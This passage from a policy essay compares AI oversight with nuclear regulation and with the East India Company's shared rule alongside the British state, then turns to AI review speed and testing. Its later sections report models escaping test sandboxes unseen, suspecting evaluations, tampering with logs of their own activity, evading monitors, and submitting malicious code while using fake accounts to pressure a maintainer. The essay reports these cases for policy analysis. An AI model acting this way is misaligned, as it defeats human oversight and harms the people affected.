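The 1946 act took little private property because the government had already paid for most of what the act covered, including the plants the Army built during the war. AI companies and their investors have paid for most of today's data centers and models, so a similar takeover would cost far more.

Physical control would also be much harder for AI models than for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium that enters and leaves a plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, and a loss of that size would show up in the plant's records. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copying. A model with 2 trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up 4 terabytes. It would fit on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection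 could send it in about nine hours.

Belfield compares his project to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. The project would train a model and send its weights to licensed organizations in each member country, and inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model to do something dangerous. But a power station uses up its fuel, so a supplier can punish cheating by stopping deliveries, whereas a licensee that copied the weights could run the model indefinitely. Keeping the weights in one place and letting members send questions to the model would be safer, as Belfield recognizes, though members would then depend on whoever ran the servers.

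Chips are a better counterpart to fissile material because they are countable. Their supply is even more concentrated than that of nuclear goods. Belfield notes that many stages of chip production have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

| | Fissile material | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
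| Does theft leave a visible gap? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the owner take it back? | Yes | Not once someone has a hidden copy | Yes, if the owner can find them |
| What does another unit require? | Large, conspicuous plants | A few hours of copying | A handful of specialized companies |
| How much does a dangerous project need? | An amount set by physics | One copy | Less as methods improve |

The last row shows the main weakness of controlling chips. The amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has not changed much since 1945, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A limit that covers every dangerous project today could miss some in a few years. Belfield accepts that large gains in training efficiency, or ways to train a model across many scattered sites, would undermine his proposals.

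### Peer inspection for AI developers

INPO may be easier to copy than the 1946 act because it does not depend on controlling a material. AI developers are also exposed to each other's failures to some extent, since Congress would probably restrict them all if one company's model helped someone cause a disaster. Their chief executives are few enough to meet in one room and compare safety ratings, as the utilities' leaders do.

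Utilities in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so a company in Pennsylvania lost nothing by teaching one in Ohio how to run its reactor. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and neither would want the other's engineers examining an unreleased model. Inspectors would probably have to be permanent staff of the inspection body, with a long wait before they could join a developer. A developer might also win customers when a rival's model went offline, which weakens the sense of shared fate that made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) work.

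Congress could strengthen industry inspection of AI developers by copying the rule that makes all reactor owners contribute after a nuclear accident. If five developers each had to pay up to $5 billion toward a catastrophe that any one of them caused, each would have a reason to want the other four inspected properly. Insurers could also charge developers with good inspection ratings less, although they have little data for setting prices.

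None of this would replace the power to close a plant. INPO had criticized Philadelphia Electric for years, but the company changed only after the NRC shut down its reactors. The September 2026 accord between AI companies and President Trump provides for outside auditors but gives nobody a comparable power.

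## The East India Company and the British state

The East India Company, a private British company, conquered territory in India in the eighteenth century, and the British government then spent decades gaining control over how the company ruled it. From 1784 to 1858 the two governed British India together. In American nuclear energy, by contrast, the government owned the dangerous material from the start and chose which companies could handle it.

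### How a trading company came to govern

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. A voyage took about five months, so the Crown let the Company use powers that normally belong to a government. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022), the first charter let the Company make laws and punish offenders. Later grants let it raise its own forces, make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, govern Bombay and mint coins.

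The Company's trading posts grew into towns that needed governing. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes how the Company built a fort at Madras, attracted Indian merchants with tax exemptions, and passed part of the trade revenue to local rulers.

*The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) argues that the Company was a political body long before it ruled an empire. It collected taxes, looked after public health, waged war and founded colonies, so historians now often call it a company-state, a corporation with its own institutions of government. Reviews in History notes that this challenges an older belief that the Company became an imperial power hesitantly and almost without noticing.

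Srivastava, who used the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders, places an important change later, after the Company conquered Bengal in 1757, when its leaders increasingly described their authority as a right of their own. The Company had won a suit it brought against an unlicensed trader in 1683, but the court held that its power over trade came from the king. The two accounts are compatible, since the Company could have acted like a government for decades before it claimed to be one independently of the Crown.

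### The dual government of Bengal

Bengal belonged to the Mughal Empire, but its governor, the nawab, ruled it almost independently. In June 1757 the Company's troops under Robert Clive defeated the nawab at Plassey, and the Company replaced him with a ruler it preferred. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, whom the Company had also defeated, gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring provinces. The historian William Dalrymple calls this transfer an "involuntary privatisation" in an essay reprinted by Transcend Media Service as *The East India Company*.

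For the next seven years Bengal had two governments. The Company took the revenue and controlled the army. The nawab remained formally responsible for policing and criminal justice, but he lived on an allowance from the Company and could pay for little without its help. The division existed mainly on paper, because one Indian official, Muhammad Reza Khan, both collected Bengal's taxes for the Company and ran the nawab's administration.

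The arrangement suited the Company. Clive told the directors that keeping a nawab as ruler in name would let them have all the revenue without offending other European traders, who might refuse to recognize a rival company as Bengal's ruler. The Company could also take money from the province without accepting a ruler's duties to its people, which remained with a nawab who lacked the means to carry them out.

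### The famine of 1769–70

Drought and bad harvests brought famine to Bengal in 1769. The Environment & Society Portal reports that as many as ten million people died, a third of the population, and Borah's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* also puts the toll at about ten million. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, gives a range from at least one million to perhaps ten million in a Bloomberg column (*AI is power-hungry in that other way*, ThePrint, 2026).

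The range is wide partly because nobody had counted the population. The estimate that a third of the people died goes back to Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772. Srivastava writes that the Company began taxing 10 million Bengalis in 1765, while Clive told Parliament in 1769 that it ruled 20 million people. If a third died, the toll would be about 3.3 million or 6.7 million, and a toll of ten million would imply a population of about 30 million.

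Historians also disagree about how far to blame the Company. The Environment & Society Portal lists British economic and administrative policies among the causes, along with drought and poor harvests. Mukunda says the Company raised taxes during the famine, and Hastings himself reported that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. Suppose a village normally grew 100 sacks of rice and paid tax worth 40 of them, leaving 60. If drought cut the harvest by 40% and the tax stayed the same, the village would keep only 20 sacks, a third of what it kept before.

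In *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?*, Roy (2016) warns against explaining famines entirely by geography or entirely by politics, and adds that officials often lacked the knowledge to act well. The argument mainly concerns the nineteenth century, but it may apply even more to a company that had been collecting Bengal's taxes for only four years. Ignorance does not explain why the Company kept up its tax demands after people had begun to starve. The drought probably started the famine, and the tax policy made it worse, though nobody can say how many deaths each caused.

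The British government had its own interest in Bengal's taxes because it had required the Company to pay it £400,000 a year since 1767. The directors also kept paying shareholders dividends of 12% or more, despite the famine and an expensive war in southern India (Chandra 1932, *The Relations Between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners*). By July 1772 the Company was more than £1 million short of what it urgently needed, and it asked the government for a loan. That year Hastings ended the dual government in Bengal on the directors' orders, and the Company took direct charge of the taxes.

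### The Regulating Act of 1773

Parliament lent the Company money and, in return, passed the Regulating Act. The act put a governor-general and four councillors in charge of Bengal, with authority over the Company's governments in Madras and Bombay. Parliament itself named the first five men, with Hastings as governor-general. The act also set up a royal court in Calcutta and required the directors to show ministers the letters they received from India about revenue, civil affairs and military affairs.

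The prime minister, Lord North, had suggested that the Company's territory belonged to the state. The Company and its supporters in Parliament objected, and North dropped the question. The act therefore gave the government a part in ruling Bengal without settling who had final authority there.

Most provisions of the Regulating Act of 1773 worked badly. Hastings had one of five votes on the council, and three of the other councillors regularly outvoted him until one of them died in 1776. The act did not define the new court's jurisdiction, so the court clashed with the Company's own courts. Ministers could read reports from India, but until 1781 they had no right to see the orders the Company sent out, so they learned about a policy only after it had begun to take effect.

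In 1782 the House of Commons called for Hastings's removal. The directors agreed in August, but the shareholders refused, and in October the directors reversed their decision because Hastings was managing a war. Parliament had appointed him, but to dismiss him it needed either the Company's cooperation or a new law.

The politician Charles James Fox then proposed a bill to give the Company's powers to seven commissioners. Parliament would choose the first commissioners, and the king would choose later ones. Critics feared that Fox's party would control every well-paid job in India and use them to win support in Britain. King George III used his influence to defeat the bill in the House of Lords in December 1783, then dismissed the government.

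### Pitt's India Act of 1784

The next prime minister, William Pitt, negotiated with the Company's directors before drafting his own law. Pitt's India Act left the Company in place and put a government body, the Board of Control, above it. The Board had up to six members, including at least two senior ministers, and the king could dismiss any of them at will. The Company's 24 directors, the Court of Directors, kept control of trade and most appointments.

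Every order to India about government, war or revenue went through both bodies:

1. The directors drafted a letter, called a dispatch, and sent it to the Board with the relevant papers.
2. The Board had 14 days to approve the draft or change it, and it had to give written reasons for any change.
3. The directors could ask the Board to reconsider, but if it insisted, they had to sign the altered dispatch and send it.
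4. If the Board wanted an order that the directors had not proposed, it could tell them to draft one. If they did nothing for 14 days, it could write the order itself and make them send it.

The Board could not write to India in its own name. It sent secret orders about war and peace through a committee of three directors, who had to forward them without telling the other 21. Shareholders could no longer overturn any decision that the Board and the directors agreed on.

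| Decision | Under the 1773 Act | Under the 1784 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Orders about government | Directors | Directors draft; the Board can approve, alter or dictate |
| Trade | Directors | Directors |
| Senior appointments | Parliament names the first governor-general and council | Directors, or the king if they leave a post empty for two months |
| Dismissal of senior officials | Needs the Company's agreement | Directors or the Crown, each acting alone |
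| Disputes about the government's powers | No set procedure | The king and his Privy Council decide |

Formally, this rule required the consent of both the directors and the Board, but a court could compel the directors to sign, so the Board had the final say on questions of government.

The Board's 14-day deadline for reviewing dispatches soon proved too short for long ones. According to Foster (1917), in *The India Board (1784-1858)*, the Company therefore sent the Board an unofficial early draft for its staff to examine at leisure. The 14 days began only when the directors submitted the official version, after most disagreements had been resolved. The Company's secretary testified in 1852 that more than half of the early drafts came back unchanged and that the Board altered no more than 5% of the official ones.

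### How the two bodies settled disputes

Foster found only two disputes that the directors fought to the end, and they lost both. One concerned a Major Hart, who had supplied rice to the army. The Board wanted to pay his claim on terms the directors thought exorbitant, and the argument lasted from 1808 to 1816. The Privy Council ruled for the Board, a court ordered the directors to comply, and they signed. The other arose in 1832, when the directors tried to withdraw a draft about a bank's claims against an Indian ruler after the Board had altered it. The judges held that the directors had accepted the Board's right to change the draft by submitting it.

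The directors had real power over officials. They dismissed Lord William Bentinck as governor of Madras, and the Board of Control could soften their criticism of him but not save his job. A gap in the law also meant that the Board could order spending in India but not in Britain. Chandra points out that it therefore could not make the directors buy greatcoats for soldiers who needed them.

An official of the Board of Control told Parliament in 1832 that disputes between the Board and the Company's directors over their powers had been "very few indeed." The two may usually have agreed, or the directors may have learned not to resist. At least some of their cooperation was unwilling. The directors had strongly opposed opening Indian trade to competitors, but in 1813 the Board made them sign a dispatch celebrating it. They protested that such language served only "to humiliate and degrade them."

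Members of the Board could also expect large rewards for pleasing the Company they supervised. Henry Dundas ran the Board in practice from 1784 to 1801, chairing 33 of its 34 meetings in the first half of 1785. When he left, the Company gave him a pension of £2,000 a year in gratitude for his help in extending its monopoly. After his death it voted £20,000 toward his debts.

Neither the Company's directors nor the government's Board of Control could closely supervise officials in India, because a letter and its reply took about ten months. The 1784 Act declared conquest contrary to British policy and generally forbade new wars without the directors' consent, but the Company fought the southern kingdom of Mysore again in 1789–92 and in 1798–99. Company disobedience does not fully explain these wars, since Lord Mornington, the governor-general during the second, had been a member of the Board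 until 1797.

### Why it lasted and what ended it

The system lasted 74 years because both sides gained from it, although Lord Curzon, a later viceroy of India, thought a committee of lunatics could hardly have designed a madder one. Ministers gained control of policy but left appointments to the directors, which avoided the objection that had defeated Fox's bill. The directors also kept their trade, and they benefited because ministers now had to defend the government of India in Parliament. This fits Krasner's condition that shared authority lasts while each party would lose by breaking it. The Board's right to make the final decision on questions of government also prevented the deadlock that Hobbes expected from divided power.

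But the Company's share of authority kept shrinking. It needed Parliament to renew its powers about every 20 years, and Parliament usually took something away. In 1813 the Company lost its monopoly of trade with India. In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's commercial business, which brought nearly everything it still did under the Board. An act of 1853 cut the number of directors to 18, let the Crown appoint six of them, and opened the Indian civil service to competitive examination. The act took away much of the patronage the 1784 compromise had protected.

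In 1857 Indian soldiers and many civilians rebelled against the Company's rule. Parliament responded in August 1858 by transferring the government of India to the Crown. The president of the Board became the first secretary of state for India, and the Board's staff merged with the Company's. Foster thought the end of Company rule was inevitable and the rebellion only hastened it.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the Company, warned Parliament in the early 1850s against giving the administration of India to a single minister. He predicted "the most complete despotism that could possibly exist," because Parliament and the public paid too little attention to India to restrain the minister. Mill was defending his employer, but the Company's directors at least gave ministers a second opinion from people who had lived in India.

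The period as a whole looks more like the state slowly absorbing the Company than the two stably sharing authority. Daily business was stable for decades, but only Parliament could rewrite the terms, and it could always do so. From 1833 the Company had no trade of its own to protect, and by 1858 the state could take over most of its work by changing a few titles. The division of authority protected British politicians and shareholders from each other, but it did little for the people of India, who had no vote in Parliament or the Company.

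### Comparisons with AI companies

Several writers compare AI companies with the East India Company. Mukunda argues that AI companies are converting wealth into political power, and cites a G7 summit where their executives were treated almost as equals of national leaders. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper, compares the Company's move from trading to governing with the spread of AI services in countries that cannot inspect, copy or refuse them. On this view, countries first come to depend on a company, and that dependence later lets the company set the rules.

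Dalrymple has drawn attention to the Company's lobbying, writing in a 2026 essay reported by Common Dreams that about 40% of members of Parliament owned its shares. Mukunda's figure for the 1770s is lower, at almost one member in four, and includes members on the Company's payroll as well as shareholders. Either figure would help explain why Parliament was slow to act. The comparison with AI companies' spending on elections is reasonable but limited.

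The comparison is much weaker on force. Mukunda concedes that no AI company has anything like the Company's army of about 260,000 men. Dalrymple, quoted by History News Network, calls today's largest corporations "tame beasts" compared with the Company. AI companies also cannot tax people or try them in their own courts. The House of Commons was unable to get a governor-general dismissed in 1782, whereas the US Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models taken offline within hours in June 2026.

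Mukunda also simplifies the history when he says the Company answered only to its shareholders and that nationalization after the rebellion broke its power. By then the Board had been able to overrule the directors for more than 70 years. Dalrymple told The Daily Beast that the Company and the state were in a long "tussle" in which each seemed to be winning at times. Singh and Reuel argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that AI companies and states can strengthen as well as weaken each other. The Company's history supports their argument, because the state rescued the Company in 1773 and had already been taking a share of its Indian revenue.

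## How AI's speed and secrecy affect a divided system

The officials who supervised the East India Company had 14 days to review an order. The order then spent about five months at sea, so the review added little to the delay. Frontier models change much faster than the government of Bengal did, and an agency that spends two months testing a model may finish after the developer has built a better one.

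### How far models advance during a review

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, usually in software, that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the estimated time a skilled person would need to do it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length models can handle doubles about every 110 days. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026.

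At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) during a review of *d* days. The last column of the table shows the growth if the doubling time halved, which could happen if models take over more of the research.

| Length of review | Growth at the current pace | Growth if the doubling time halved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 60 days | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

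During a 60-day review, the best models would therefore go from 27-hour tasks to tasks of about 39 hours.

The doubling time looks reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Task lengths would still grow 1.4-fold to 1.5-fold over 60 days. The task lengths themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 27 hours could really be 12 or 62.

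Other critics doubt that METR's tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to internal data from OpenAI and Google, where models handle much shorter tasks. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

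These are good reasons to expect models to improve faster at some things than at others. They are less reassuring about hacking, the ability American officials have worried about most, because an attacker can also check at once whether an exploit works. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose well above the earlier trend in the British government's hacking tests and exhausted the test suite.

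### The model under review and the model in use

Most of the proposed reviews delay only a model's release, so the developer's staff can go on using it in their research.

METR's researchers had unusual access to Anthropic in the late summer and fall of 2026, when they spent 11 weeks there studying internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If an agency had begun a 60-day review of one of them at the end of July, Anthropic would have finished training at least one newer model before the review ended.

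METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Employees who used the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. Those guesses were probably too high, or something else was holding the research back, since progress only doubled.

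If the pace of research stayed constant, a 60-day review would leave the tested model about 1.5-fold behind the developer's best one. The gap would be larger if the model under review sped up the developer's research, and a backlog at the agency would widen it further.

The review could still be worthwhile because it gives banks and hospitals time to fix their software before the public gets a powerful hacking tool, and developers would have newer models than the public even without it. But officials who had cleared the public model would know little about the internal model that carried the most risk. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, which would narrow this gap. The quarterly checks that Helen Toner favors would also cover internal models, although at the current pace the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow 1.8-fold between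 checks.

### What public testers have to work with

The US government's testing center, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP puts the figure at about $15 million for fiscal 2026 by counting part of a government loan. IFP estimated the center needs $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and set basic standards, and $84 million to be properly equipped.

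A House committee advanced a bill in June that would authorize $20 million a year for the center, below even the lower estimate. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

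Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a much better position. It says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, access to leading models before release, and priority use of public computing programs worth over £1.5 billion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

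Both budgets are far smaller than the companies'. A developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year, more than 300 times CAISSI's budget and about 40 times AISI's. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a public authority does not need to match that spending. But the developer can hire the people the authority needs and give them more computing power.

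Access can make up for some of the difference. METR is a nonprofit that takes no payment for its evaluations, yet its researchers learned things at Anthropic that governments could not have found in published documents. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, they concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

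Anthropic, however, had invited METR and redacted much of the evidence behind the findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from the public and competitors, but a weaker one for withholding them from an agency that can protect secrets. Since real authority tends to follow knowledge, such an agency would gain more from a legal right to the unredacted evidence than from another veto.

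### Models that suspect a test

Even testers with full access have to work out whether a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might get worse. By December AISI had evidence from its own tests, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated."

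AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies commonly use one frontier model to monitor another. The monitor reads the other model's actions and its written reasoning. This works best when a model has to write its reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

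Another experiment told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The result exaggerates the danger in ordinary use, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of all its runs. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps. But the increase over earlier models matters more than the 45% figure itself, because monitors are the main way to supervise agents that work too fast for people to follow.

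In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This does not prove that suspicion improved its behavior. A model that suspects a test nearly everywhere might behave just as carefully in real use. Testers would need to compare its behavior in tests and in real use, and a developer has far more records of real use than a public authority does.

Those records may not be fully reliable either. 凤凰网 also reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with logs of their own activity and weaken monitoring of work inside the company. Their written reasoning still revealed what they were doing, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered it. A law on internal deployment would depend on such logs, so it would need to require copies that the agents could not change.

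Testing can also cause harm. During AISI's hacking tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the attempt did no real-world harm. AISI has since tightened its sandboxes and monitoring. Scott Sagan's warning about extra guards at nuclear sites applies here, because each new institution that tests a dangerous model is another place from which it could escape.

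### Copied weights and developers abroad

Neither the company nor the government has much authority over a model once someone else has its weights. Faster research makes theft more damaging, because a rival could use the stolen model to speed up its own work.

Anthropic has tied its security plans to this risk. According to Rodriguez, it plans to take specific steps to make its models harder to steal by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached that point. METR later estimated that the company was very close, so Anthropic may have less time for this work than it expected.

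Open-weight models limit how long a domestic law can keep an AI capability from spreading. If developers who publish their weights are six months behind the frontier, an equally capable model could be available to anyone six months after an agency blocks a dangerous one. By then, the frontier would have advanced about threefold at METR's rate. Blocking the model would still allow time to prepare. On October 22, governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect them after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Several months' warning would have let them fix the flaws with less disruption.

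Developers abroad are outside an American agency's reach. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed creating a channel for communicating about AI risks, according to *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026). Such a channel could help the two governments warn each other about an accident, but it would not stop a developer in either country from releasing a model.

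A model might also escape both parties' control on its own. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American testing center who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Many people would put the risk lower, but a shutdown order to a developer works only if the developer can still carry it out. In his 2026 lectures (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), Christiano explained why shutting down such models would be harder than it sounds and called for shared safety standards and international coordination.

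### What either party could do with the strongest models

A model that nobody else has can give its owner great power. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the blogger Zvi pointed out in *Claude Mythos* that the company could in theory have exploited the flaws the model found in every major operating system and browser. He also hoped the government would not take over the model for its own attacks.

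A government could use a frontier model to break into its opponents' computers, or to read millions of private messages and pick out its critics. In the past it would have needed many analysts, some of whom might have refused or told a journalist. A model that follows every lawful-sounding instruction would remove that protection. Developers can train models to refuse, but the D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to treat such training as a security risk.

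A company could also use a model to spy on competitors or influence an election, or it could hide a dangerous test result from regulators, and outsiders might not even know the model existed. Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by August Anthropic had an internal model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5."

Most proposed checks on the government limit its power to block models. Anthropic's framework would require officials to treat equally capable models alike, and the Atlantic Council wants shutdown orders to expire. Neither proposal does much to limit how officials use a model they already have. An intelligence agency could use the 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 to collect software flaws for its own use. Congress could require officials to report the flaws to the software's makers unless a judge approved a delay.

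Proposed checks on companies rely more on people inside them. Evaluators with the "employee-like access" that Amodei has proposed could notice an unreported model or an unusual use of a model. They would be a better check if the company could not dismiss them and they could also report misuse by officials.

Independent public testers could help to restrain both companies and the government, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which no longer publishes its research, has become less independent. ABC News reported that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials there. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The move might bring the center more money and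 attention, but critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings. The White House has also influenced which customers get restricted models, so it would have a say in both the test findings and the decisions about access.

### Few developers, few chipmakers and shared accidents

The small number of leading AI developers makes oversight easier. The United States has only about five, so a regulator could keep a permanent team at each. A single team that spent 11 weeks at each company, as METR did at Anthropic, would need 55 weeks to visit all five, and in that time the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow more than tenfold. Having so few developers also makes agreement easier. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, although Trump and the head of Nvidia did not.

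Advanced chips can be counted and come from only a few companies. But METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so limiting the size of training runs may do less to slow progress. A limit on total computing power would be harder to avoid, since AI systems that do research also run on chips.

Developers also suffer from each other's accidents, as nuclear operators did, and sometimes the accidents have a common cause. In several of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, the same outside evaluator, Irregular, had mistakenly given the models internet access, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. In each of that summer's incidents, developers and testers took at least several days, and sometimes months, to notice what the models were doing.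 The accidents increased pressure on governments to regulate the whole industry, so each developer has a reason to care about its competitors' safety and the evaluators they share.

That reason is weaker than it was for the utilities, because a developer can gain from a competitor's setback. Galetti writes that OpenAI postponed its public share sale in September because of safety concerns, mainly over the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic, which had disclosed accidents of its own, went ahead with its sale two months later.
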